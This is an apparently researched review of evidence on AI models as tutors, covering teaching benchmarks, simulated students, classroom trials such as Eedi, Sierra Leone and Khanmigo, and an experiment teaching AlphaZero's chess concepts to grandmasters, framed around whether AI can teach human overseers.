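*TeachBench* gets closer to the functional definition of teaching, because it scores a teacher by how much the student improves. The student was a small LLM, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 60.5% of 166 mathematics questions correctly before any lessons. To prevent teachers from passing on the answers, the researchers showed them the syllabus topics behind each question but not the question itself. Lessons raised the student's score by 6.0 to 7.6 percentage points, depending on the teacher. Giving the student the list of topics without a lesson raised it by 4.4 points.

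Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points when taught by a copy of itself and 7.1 when taught by GPT-5. The best teacher was a much larger Qwen model, but the gap between the best and worst teachers was equivalent to fewer than three questions out of 166. Since a teacher that knew no more than its student did nearly as well as GPT-5, the lessons can't have worked mainly by passing on knowledge. The researchers conclude that teaching mostly helped the student make better use of what it could already do, because without lessons it answered 97.6% of the questions correctly at least once in 64 attempts. However, the questions were multiple choice, so some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

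Giving the teachers worked examples made their lessons less effective. The gain from GPT-5's lessons fell from 7.1 points to 4.1. The gain from Claude 4 Opus's lessons fell to 2.7, less than the student gained from the list of topics alone. In the transcripts, teachers with examples tended to correct the student's errors on those examples and neglect the general idea.

In physics and chemistry, the student did worse after lessons. Its chemistry score fell by 5.7 points with GPT-5 as the teacher and by 5.2 points when it received only the list of topics. The drop therefore seems to come more from extra text distracting a small model than from bad teaching.

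*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic simulated students are, using about 1,900 online conversations between human tutors and middle-school pupils. At each point in a conversation, an LLM had to write the pupil's next message.

When the real pupil made a mistake, LLMs given only instructions or an example made the same mistake 1% to 3% of the time. They gave too many correct answers, and those given an example wrote about 11 words per message, compared with about four for the real pupils. Small models that Scarlatos and colleagues trained on real conversations were closer to real pupils in style and behaviour, but still matched only 5% to 8% of the mistakes. Even an LLM given a summary of that pupil's behaviour, including errors, matched only 19%. Nobody knows how well a perfect simulator would do, since pupils are unpredictable.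 But the results suggest that training on real students' answers, which the earlier work on estimating student struggles had not tried, helps only a little with mistakes.

An artificial student that is too able and too cooperative makes any tutor look good. It is an especially misleading test of whether a tutor can deal with misconceptions, because it has so few of the ones real students have.

### How much help models give

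*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) classified 14,637 replies from a general-purpose chatbot to 203 students who asked it for help on a university AI course. In 55% of the replies the chatbot gave a complete solution, and in another 40% it explained an approach that the student still had to apply. It gave hints in only 0.3% of replies and asked the student to think or try something in 2%.

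The conversations date from 2024 and 2025, and the chatbot was GPT-4o-mini, instructed only to be a helpful assistant. Lee and colleagues found that knowing how much help a student received barely improved predictions of their exam results. But nearly all the students received a lot of help, so the data provide little evidence about what would have happened with less.

Newer models also give too much help unless told not to. *TutorMoments* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, uses transcripts of real mathematics tutoring with American pupils aged roughly seven to 13. Experienced teachers marked moments when the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier and pushing the pupil to think harder. An LLM then took over as tutor for five turns, with another LLM playing the pupil. The seven models tested included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With a plain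 instruction, they tended to help too much and rarely asked for deeper thinking. Every model did better when the instruction spelled out the trade-off.

With that fuller instruction, the models outscored the human tutors in the transcripts, who had pushed for harder thinking in only 18% of the moments that called for it. Ai2 warns against concluding that the models are better tutors. The teachers had looked for moments when the tutoring could have gone better, so the comparison is skewed against the human tutors. The models also relied heavily on asking pupils to explain their answers, while the human tutors used more varied methods and were more willing to let pupils work on their own.

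Scale Labs' *TutorBench* shows progress over a longer period. An LLM uses checklists written by expert tutors to grade models' responses to 1,490 examples from mathematics, computing and the sciences. GPT-4o, from 2024, scores 36%. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 56%, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores 57%. Most models released between those two score slightly lower, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 53%. Only Muse Spark scores much higher, at 69%. The leaderboard has no scores for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable, so it may well understate what the best current models can do.

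These percentages don't show that models teach worse than people, because no human tutors took the test. Scale Labs also kept only examples on which at least three out of five strong models had scored below 50%, so the low scores partly result from this selection. Oxford University Press' *best llm for language education* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.5% on a different benchmark, which covers language-teaching tasks such as planning lessons and giving feedback. On TutorBench, the models were weakest at offering alternative solutions, examples and analogies, averaging 37%. That weakness is more worrying for oversight, because someone who doesn't follow one explanation needs another.

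Most tutoring benchmarks also assume that students will cooperate. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, tested this assumption on 9,490 conversations from nine datasets. They used an LLM to rate each student on a scale from −1, for setting their own agenda, to 1, for following the tutor's questions and suggestions. The averages in four benchmark datasets ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. For chatbots that real students used for their studies, the averages were 0.30, 0.36 and 0.68 when developers had told the chatbot to guide students, and about zero when they had not. The 0.68 came from conversations chosen as good examples.

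Real pupils with human tutors averaged 0.76, so real students are not always uncooperative. Neagu and colleagues suggest that people find it easy to ignore a chatbot's question because nobody is there to think them rude or slow. However, the pupils with human tutors were also younger than most of the chatbot users, and their tutors led the conversation. Neagu and colleagues also say that ignoring the guidance can be reasonable, for instance when someone has been stuck for hours and just needs the answer. An overseer who has to approve a result by the evening might ignore an AI's guidance for the same reason.

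### A missing faculty or the wrong training

If LLMs lack something like the human ability to infer what a pupil is thinking, they should miss what a particular learner needs, whatever their instructions. If the problem is their training, asking or training them to teach should help.

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which usually means giving users what they ask for as quickly and completely as possible. They often do this with a reward model, a program that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. Macina and colleagues tested two highly rated reward models on pairs of replies from expert and novice teachers. The novices tended to give away the answer, while the experts used hints and questions. The reward models scored the expert's reply higher only slightly more often than chance. Training a chatbot on such scores would therefore barely favor expert teaching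 over novice teaching.

The effects of instructions also suggest that poor teaching results from how models are trained. GPT-4o's teaching score rose from 0.50 to 0.82 with the longer instruction, and a paragraph of advice couldn't have done that if the model lacked the ability to teach. Models also differ in ways that are hard to explain by a limitation common to all machines. *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors* (2026) found that ChatGPT provided over five times as much scaffolding as Gemini, although their overall scores were similar. In *CSTutorBench* (2026), a test of small models as programming tutors, two general-purpose Qwen models scored 78% and 79%, while a Qwen model specialised for writing code scored 52%. The specialised training seems to have made the model worse at helping others write code.

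Instructions can change a tutor's style without improving its judgement. A model that has learned to ask more questions will score better on most of these tests, even if it asks every student the same ones. The five turns in TutorMoments also let a model give some help and then ask for some hard thinking, regardless of which one the student needs.

Most of the evidence that AI models lack a faculty needed for teaching concerns this kind of judgement. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which LLM tutors responded only weakly to information about a student's errors, even when those errors should have changed what they taught. In another experiment it reviews, tutors that were supposed to keep to a learner's level of Spanish drifted away from it as the conversation went on. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) cites results in which leading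 models did poorly at working out what a learner knows and at judging which of two questions is harder. The models' failure to imitate pupils' mistakes also fits this pattern.

But training could also produce these weaknesses. Neagu and colleagues cite a finding that LLMs are 16 times less likely than people to ask for clarification. Training that rewards immediate answers discourages asking, which leaves a tutor with less information about the pupil. Pupils' mistakes are also scarce in the text that models learn from. In the Graph Teaching task, where the evidence about the learner is complete and clear, most models found the gap.

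Training therefore better explains why models help too much. Their weakness at keeping track of a particular learner could be a lasting limitation or could come from a lack of practice with real learners, and these experiments don't show which. None of the results shows that teaching requires a faculty that only evolution could have produced.

### Training a model to teach

Developers can train an AI tutor by having it imitate tutoring conversations. Adak and colleagues report that this increases the behaviour developers want but can damage other abilities. In one experiment, such training made models less truthful and worse at reasoning.

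SocraticLM is a version of Qwen2.5-Math trained to teach by asking questions. The training raised the share of its replies that the grader preferred to a teacher's from 6% to 39%, but lowered the share of problems it could solve from 88% to 73%. The model also became much worse at judging whether a student's solution was correct, which a tutor needs to do well. Its score on that task fell from 0.43 to 0.05.

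LearnLM avoided this, perhaps because Google started with a stronger model and mixed material written by teachers with other training data. Of the models Macina and colleagues tested, only LearnLM also taught as well in longer conversations as in short ones. Llama 3.1 70B's score, for example, fell from 0.63 to 0.49.

Developers can also reward a tutor for results. Adak and colleagues describe an experiment in which an LLM practised on simulated students. Rewarding it for students' immediate success made it more likely to give away the solution, which is the quickest way to get a problem solved. Stricter rules about good teaching reduced this, but the students then solved fewer problems in the short run. Other developers reward the tutor when another model predicts that the student will get the next question right. This reward comes closer to measuring learning, but it depends on how accurate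 the model's predictions are.

A tutor trained on a simulated student may learn tricks that work only on that student. Adak and colleagues list several ways in which simulated students mislead developers. For example, some give confused answers to questions they could answer correctly, and others improve in ways that people don't. Using an LLM to judge the lessons doesn't solve this, because it may share the simulated student's faults, and LLM judges often disagree with people about what makes a good explanation.

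So developers can easily change the incentives, but they still lack a fast and reliable measure of what to reward, as we would expect from Narayanan's account of feedback. Few researchers have measured learning. Of the 88 studies of LLM tutoring that Adak and colleagues examined, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, ten measured whether people learned, and only one tested whether they remembered the material later or could apply it to something new.

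## Trials of AI tutors with students

In trials with students, AI tutors have mostly explained school mathematics well enough, but many students hardly used them, and some used them to avoid thinking. The best result came from a physics lesson in which Harvard undergraduates learned about twice as much with an AI tutor as they did in class. The worst came from a semester at the University of Maryland, where final grades were lower in courses with an AI tutor.

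Most of this evidence is very new. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, counted 52 papers with causal evidence about AI in education, up from 20 in the initiative's review eight months earlier. Five of the new studies of AI for students took place in American schools, where the earlier review had found none.

### What human tutors achieve

Human tutoring is the obvious standard for judging an AI tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites reviews of randomised trials which found that human tutoring has an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. Intensive daily tutoring has about the same effect on struggling teenagers, but it can cost several thousand dollars per student a year.

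Software for practising mathematics usually has an effect of 0.05 to 0.20 SD. It can choose exercises at the right level and show prewritten hints, but it can't discuss a student's mistake as an AI tutor can. We might therefore expect an AI tutor to beat ordinary software and perhaps come close to a human tutor.

Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, quotes a 2016 review by Kulik and Fletcher as concluding that the older tutoring software can "match the success" of human tutors, but Oreopoulos and Low cite the same review as finding effects comparable to those of ordinary practice software. The choice of test may explain part of the difference, because effects tend to be larger on tests that closely match what the software teaches than on standardised ones.

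### What the trials compare

The size of an effect also depends on what the comparison group was doing. Only two of the main trials compare AI with human teaching. Oreopoulos and Low describe one by Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), in which Harvard undergraduates had one physics lesson from an AI tutor and another in class, in random order. In the other, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online mathematics platform for schools, compared human tutors working alone with human tutors who checked messages written by an AI (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025).

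Four trials compare AI with what students would otherwise have had. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) compared lessons that used Gemini with ordinary mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, against the usual remedial mathematics, which often involved other software. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) compared Maryland courses with and without an AI tutor. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested giving students in Ghana extra mathematics with Rori, a tutor that works through WhatsApp.

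Two trials come closer to isolating the AI's effect. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested practice software called NUMI with and without its AI tutor. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had high-school students practise mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4, a version that held back answers, or no AI.

In the last two trials, every student had an AI tutor. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), Robinson, Gormley and colleagues gave some pupils a person to encourage them while they used an AI reading tutor. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Angel Chung and colleagues, compared two ways of choosing practice problems.

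| Trial | Students | Length | AI | Comparison group | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 undergraduates | Two lessons | Tutor built for the course | Well-run class | Test straight afterwards | About double the gain |
| Google and Eedi | 165, aged 13–15 | Seven weeks | LearnLM, with human checks | Human tutors alone | First question on next topic | 66.2% right, against 60.7% |
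| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763, aged 13 or older | Eight weeks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Ordinary lessons | Mathematics test | +0.258 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | About 2,500, aged roughly 11–14 | Two school years | Khanmigo | Usual remedial lessons | Standardised mathematics test | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates | One semester | GPT-4o | Same courses without the tutor | Final grades | −0.37 SD |
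| Henkel and colleagues | About 500 | First year of the programme | Rori | No extra mathematics | Growth in mathematics scores | +0.36 SD |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Over 6,000, aged roughly 11–14 | One class period | NUMI's tutor | Same software without AI | Test a week later | About +3 percentage points at best |
| Bastani and colleagues | High-school students | Practice, then an exam | GPT-4 | No AI | Exam without AI | 17% worse; no clear effect with guarded version |
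| Robinson and colleagues | 355, aged roughly 6–11 | 14 to 31 weeks | Reading tutor for everyone | No human encouragement | Reading test | No improvement from encouragement |
| Chung and colleagues | Nearly 800 high-school students | Five months | GPT-4o tutor for everyone | Fixed order of problems | Final exam | +0.15 SD from chosen problems |

News reports often convert these effects into months of learning, but the conversions are inconsistent. Barshay (2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*) reports that the research organisation Accelerate equated 0.11 SD with three extra months. On that scale, the 0.258 SD from Sierra Leone would be about seven months, but Google's team equated it with 1.2 to 1.7 years, using typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. Chung's team converted its effect into six to nine months of schooling, although it would be about four months on Accelerate's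 scale. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

### AI against human teachers

The Harvard result is the most impressive, because the trial compared an AI tutor with a well-designed class rather than a dull lecture. But the AI taught each student individually while the teachers had a whole class, so some of the advantage may come from one-to-one tuition, which a human tutor could also have provided. The students also took the tests immediately after each lesson, so the results don't show how much they remembered later.

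The Eedi trial compares AI with human tutors more directly. When students got the first question on a topic wrong, some received a prewritten hint and others entered a text chat. For each chat, the platform randomly assigned a human tutor either to write the messages or to check drafts from LearnLM, Google's teaching model. Students then tried the same question again before moving to the next topic.

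| Help after a mistake | Right on second attempt | Right on first question of next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The difference of 5.5 percentage points on the next topic is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 points in favour of the human tutors to 12.4 points in favour of LearnLM, and Google and Eedi put the probability that LearnLM's students really did better at 93.6%. The notes to an episode of the Mr Barton Maths Podcast with Eedi's chief impact officer give a possible reason for the difference, which is that LearnLM kept asking questions, while human tutors who were short of time tended to step in too early.

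In this trial, a qualified teacher read every message LearnLM drafted before sending it, so LearnLM did not teach anyone by itself. The teachers changed at most two characters in 76.4% of the drafts. But their changes to the rest may have mattered a great deal, and the trial can't show how the students would have done without them. Eedi's *Launched* describes a follow-up with 1,525 students in which people again review every AI message.

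AI can also help by advising the human tutor. The SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* describe a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies that tutors can use or edit. Students whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the benefit was up to nine points for students with less experienced or lower-rated tutors. So an AI can supply knowledge of good teaching that a human tutor lacks, even when the tutor is the one talking to the student.

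### AI against ordinary lessons

The lessons in Sierra Leone combined Gemini with a good deal of human teaching. A teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The teachers used Gemini in about half of their mathematics lessons. They used its Guided Learning feature, which asks questions and avoids giving solutions.

An effect of 0.258 SD is close to the average for human tutoring, and an independent company wrote and ran the tests. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be nearly zero or almost half a standard deviation. The pair work and discussion may also have contributed to the effect. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but only those with Gemini had instructions to use it in their lessons. *Teaching with Gemini* treats the teachers' role as essential.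 Some results are also missing. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their trials, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test out of 1,763 enrolled.

The report also gives a larger effect, 0.380 SD, for pupils who completed the planned 12 hours with Gemini, roughly the result of dividing 0.258 by the 69% of pupils who reached 12 hours. That calculation assumes that pupils who did fewer hours gained nothing, which seems unlikely. The report also estimates a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, which would come to only about 0.19 SD over 12 hours.

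Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The effect was 0.195 standard deviations (SD) larger for each additional SD in a pupil's starting score. If the average effect was 0.258 SD, a pupil who started one SD below average would have gained about 0.06 SD, and one who started one SD above average would have gained about 0.45 SD.

The Ghana trial had an even larger effect, but its students used an hour of their study time each week for extra mathematics. We can't tell how much they would have learned by spending that hour with a textbook.

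The Tennessee students were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions. Some year groups spent these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, and the others carried on as usual. The gains were about 0.06 SD over a school year, or 0.08 SD in the second year alone. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan prefers a figure of 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole of the second year. He founded Khan Academy, so he has an interest in the larger number. As in Sierra Leone, it comes from scaling up the average effect, and will be too high if students who left the sessions kept some of the benefit.

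Khanmigo may have contributed very little to these gains. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that each hour of practice raised scores by 0.0072 SD. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor had found 0.0047 SD per hour on average, and 0.0086 SD in classes that turned practice into new skills most efficiently. At 0.0072 SD per hour, a student would need about 42 hours to gain 0.3 SD. Students practised for about half an hour a week, so this would take more than 80 weeks of lessons. But no group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the comparison with earlier research is only suggestive.

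NUMI provides the missing comparison, but for only one lesson. Its AI tutor appears next to the exercise and tries to guide students without giving the answer. Oreopoulos and colleagues also randomly assigned some students to a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could move on.

Students with the AI worked more slowly, completing about one fewer question in the opening exercise, but they were more accurate on the questions they reached. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right. The mastery rule made students practise more without clearly improving their results a week later. The AI seemed to help most when combined with the rule. Students with both the AI and the rule scored about three percentage points higher on the first topic they had practised than students with only the rule, but no higher on the corresponding topic they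 hadn't practised.

This difference is only marginally significant, but it's about as large as the effect of practising the topic at all. Oreopoulos and colleagues think the rule gave students a reason to understand the help, because they would soon have to answer another question alone.

### Were the explanations poor?

In school mathematics, bad explanations are probably not the main reason for AI tutors' weak results. Eedi and Google reviewed LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. NUMI's students recovered from mistakes better with the AI than without it. In the Khanmigo trial, students mostly didn't get as far as an explanation.

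The teachers who checked LearnLM's drafts were more concerned about timing. Of their changes, 44.3% adjusted the pace, usually to avoid exasperating a student. The drafts would follow a correct answer with a prompt to dig deeper when the student already understood it and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of the changes adjusted the tone, such as by adding a personal greeting or removing an emoji that seemed fake.

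A tutor that keeps questioning a student who already understands is failing to track what the student knows, and LLMs showed the same weakness in laboratory tests. LearnLM's students learned in this trial despite this weakness, but a person was there to correct it.

### Students who avoid the effort

Bastani and colleagues showed that an AI can explain things correctly and still leave students worse off. Students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower than them on a later exam taken without it. They had apparently been getting answers from GPT-4 instead of working them out.

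Good practice scores can hide this problem from everyone, including the student. A correct answer normally shows that the student can do that type of question, but with GPT-4 open it may show only that the student can copy. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern more widely, with students doing better while they have AI but showing mixed results once they have to work without it.

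The guarded version of GPT-4 raised practice scores even more and avoided the harm, but students who used it did no better on the exam than those without AI. The reason isn't clear, though Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that students may have lost interest when they realised it wouldn't give them the answers. Designing a tutor to withhold answers doesn't ensure that students will work through the problems themselves.

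Khanmigo also withholds answers, and its records show how students respond. These are the kinds of message that they sent during mathematics exercises:

| Message to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to one of its questions, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
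| Something unrelated, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret because Khanmigo's questions often call for them. A student who types "6 x 8" when asked how she got 48 is doing what a good tutor would want. But only about one student message in seven contained a question or reasoning expressed in words.

The results from Maryland are more worrying, because the tutor seems to have replaced other ways of learning. Liu and colleagues studied 30 instructors, about half of whom added a GPT-4o tutor to their courses. The tutor could draw on the course materials, and instructors could set it to teach directly or to guide students. Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the tutor than in other sections of the same course. Students' recorded participation in online activities, including discussions, quizzes and assignments, fell by 0.90 SD.

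About three-quarters of requests to the Maryland tutor were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11.3% were for practice or help preparing for tests, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Students who used the tutor were also more likely than non-users to report asking their instructors fewer questions. Across all the courses, the fall in grades was 0.29 SD and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With only 30 instructors, differences between them could easily affect this result.

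Students may learn to use an AI tutor better if someone supervises them. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that requests for solutions fell from 25% of pupils' questions in the first week to 10% in the last in Sierra Leone. Those pupils had good reason not to copy answers they couldn't explain, because they worked beside a partner with a teacher in the room and had a class discussion coming up.

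### Students who don't use the tutor

Lack of use is a separate problem from avoiding effort. A student who asks GPT-4 for every answer avoids effort while using it heavily, and one who never opens the reading tutor might be working hard at something else. Researchers call lack of use the "five-percent problem" because, as a rough rule, only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend.

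In the reading trials, pupils were supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week. Among those working without a person to encourage them, 39% in one school district and 47% in the other never used the tutor. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, though the maker recommended at least 30. The pupils who did use it were more likely to be good readers already.

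In Tennessee, 96% of students sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student sent none on two-thirds of the days they practised, and asked for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open by itself shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, so having to click an icon was evidently not what had been stopping them.

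Barshay describes a more encouraging example, a tutor called Goblins that 6,000 pupils in Arizona could use. Half of them did at least two problems a week on it. Pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, in Spanish if they preferred, and the real teacher chose the problems. The regular users scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less, but this wasn't a randomised trial, and pupils who do more mathematics may be keener. Only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, which is close to the usual 5%.

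If lack of use is the main problem, better explanations won't help much, because students have to open the tutor to benefit from them. Most of these trials used models from 2023 to 2025. Newer models may well explain better, but they would also need to be more inviting. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) similarly found that the main constraint with Khan Academy in India was organising sustained, productive use, not the technology or its content.

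### Is motivating a learner part of teaching?

Sal Khan told Chalkbeat that the Khanmigo trial had highlighted "how much motivation matters". If motivating students is part of a teacher's job, the AI tutors in these trials were much worse teachers than their explanations suggest. If it isn't, the trials in which students ignored the tutor are weak evidence of how well AI can teach.

Under the functional definition, motivating someone counts as teaching if the teacher adapts to that learner and the learner learns more as a result. A timetable that puts everyone in front of Khanmigo at ten o'clock doesn't count, because it's the same for everyone. A tutor who sees that a boy is about to give up and skips a follow-up question to keep him working is teaching him, provided he then learns more. The teachers who adjusted LearnLM's pace were trying to do this.

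Robinson and colleagues tested whether human helpers could supply the motivation while the AI did the explaining. The helpers, who were after-school staff in one district and older pupils in the other, met small groups of pupils, asked how they were and encouraged them, but didn't teach reading. Their groups read 71% more stories in the first district and 80% more in the second, but from such a low starting point that the extra use came to only about 22 minutes over the whole programme in the first district and 98 minutes in the second. Reading scores didn't improve, so there is no evidence that this encouragement amounted to teaching.

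Oreopoulos and Low suggest that human attention may be the most important part of tutoring. This is plausible, since students may try harder for someone who will notice if they don't. But the reading trials show that having a person nearby isn't enough. A good human tutor also knows the subject, sees where a student has gone wrong and decides what to do next. The 0.3 SD average for human tutoring combines the effects of attention and these skills, and nobody has separated them.

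Chung and colleagues' trial suggests that a machine can help motivate students through its choice of problems. Nearly 800 Taiwanese high-school students volunteered to learn the programming language Python, all with the same AI tutor. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the others, a separate algorithm chose the difficulty of the next problem based on their answers, how often they revised their code and how they talked to the tutor.

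Students whose problems adapted to them did better on the final exam. They also spent about an hour on each part of the course, while the others spent half an hour or less. The algorithm had used a learner model to get them to practise for longer, and the extra practice alone may explain why they learned more, in which case the algorithm taught them largely by motivating them.

Chung pointed out that "students usually don't know what they don't know", so they can't be relied on to ask for the right help. This applies to overseers too. Unlike most 12-year-olds in a remedial mathematics class, overseers have a salary and a professional duty to keep them interested, but asking an AI system for a summary is still easier than working through its argument. An overseer could follow every step of the summary and feel that she understood the result, yet be unable to find a mistake in it without the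 system's help.

### From school mathematics to new science

The trials show that an AI can help real people learn, which tests with simulated students could not show. They also give us good reason to test people after they stop using the AI. This probably applies to adults as well as children, though specialists may be more careful than teenagers about what they copy.

But the AI tutors had a lot of help that wouldn't exist for a new discovery. On Eedi, each wrong answer to a multiple-choice question corresponds to a known misconception. When a student chose one, the platform gave LearnLM the student's probable misconception and explanations of the mistake. Eedi had spent nearly a decade developing this system. If an AI proves a new theorem, nobody has tried to learn it yet, so nobody can list the usual mistakes.

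Testing an overseer on a new theory would also be harder than testing a student on school mathematics. Examiners know the right answers in school mathematics, and they know roughly what a student who understands fractions should be able to do. For a new theory, the AI may be the only one able to write the exam. Passing it would show that the overseer agreed with the AI, but she could pass even if the AI were wrong.

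Specialists could also be easier to teach than school students, because they can say precisely which step they don't follow and they know a lot that the AI can build on. The trials give mixed evidence on whether students who know more gain more. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started with stronger mathematics gained more from Gemini. In Taiwan, beginners gained from having their problems chosen for them, while students who already knew some Python did just as well with the fixed series. We can't infer much from either result about a professor learning an idea that is new to everyone.

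The AI tutors in these trials taught only material that was already in textbooks. Even the Harvard tutor taught physics that its designers understood, in a course they had taught before. To find out whether AI can teach specialists something new, researchers would have to start with something an AI has learned that people don't yet know, then test what people can do with it on their own after the AI teaches it to them.

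## Teaching people what only the machine has worked out

A chess experiment comes close to this. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted ideas from it that seemed to be missing from human play and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. But the experiment used few puzzles and had no control group, so the lessons may not have caused all of the improvement.

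### Finding an idea in a network

AlphaZero produces moves and estimates of who is winning, not explanations, so the researchers had to look for its concepts inside its neural network. The network turns each position into thousands of numbers, called activations. They treated a concept as a set of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

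To find the weights, they made use of AlphaZero's search. Before each move, the program compares many possible sequences of moves and settles on one. If an idea explains the choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen sequence than along the rejected ones. So Schut and colleagues solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t.

Here v is the set of weights, and z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations at step t of the chosen sequence and a rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small sets most of the weights to zero, so that v contains little beyond what distinguishes the sequences. The researchers reversed the inequality for ideas about preventing something.

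This produced far too many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to only a single position. The researchers tested whether each concept could help another machine. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than patterns in human games did. That removed 27.1% of the remainder, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived.

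After 50 rounds of training on a small set of examples, the machine pupils, earlier versions of AlphaZero, reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play. This fits the theory of machine teaching. But these pupils, like the simulated students in tutoring research, may be a poor guide to what people can learn.

The surviving concepts were probably at least partly familiar to grandmasters. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already found many human chess concepts in the network, even though it never trained on human games. Schut and colleagues say that the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of good play. A grandmaster therefore already knew most of the ideas involved, unlike a learner who has never imagined the right hypothesis.

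### A bishop that takes the long way round

In one of the puzzles, White has to find a good square for a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, which gives the same position as going there directly, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

That small change weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade players normally learn to avoid, and then brings out more pieces. The sacrifice works because Black's king is exposed, and White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

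After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever as it provokes h6" and added that the pawn would also give White a target for an attack. So the grandmaster could explain the move as well as repeat it. This group of puzzles was roughly about improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. Before the lesson, the grandmaster had found AlphaZero's plan in none of the group's four puzzles. Afterwards, the grandmaster found it in two of four new ones, including one where a bishop move forces a black rook into a passive position before White attacks on the other side of the board.

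### Four grandmasters

The four players were Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, and Dommaraju Gukesh, who later became world champion. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

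| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle.

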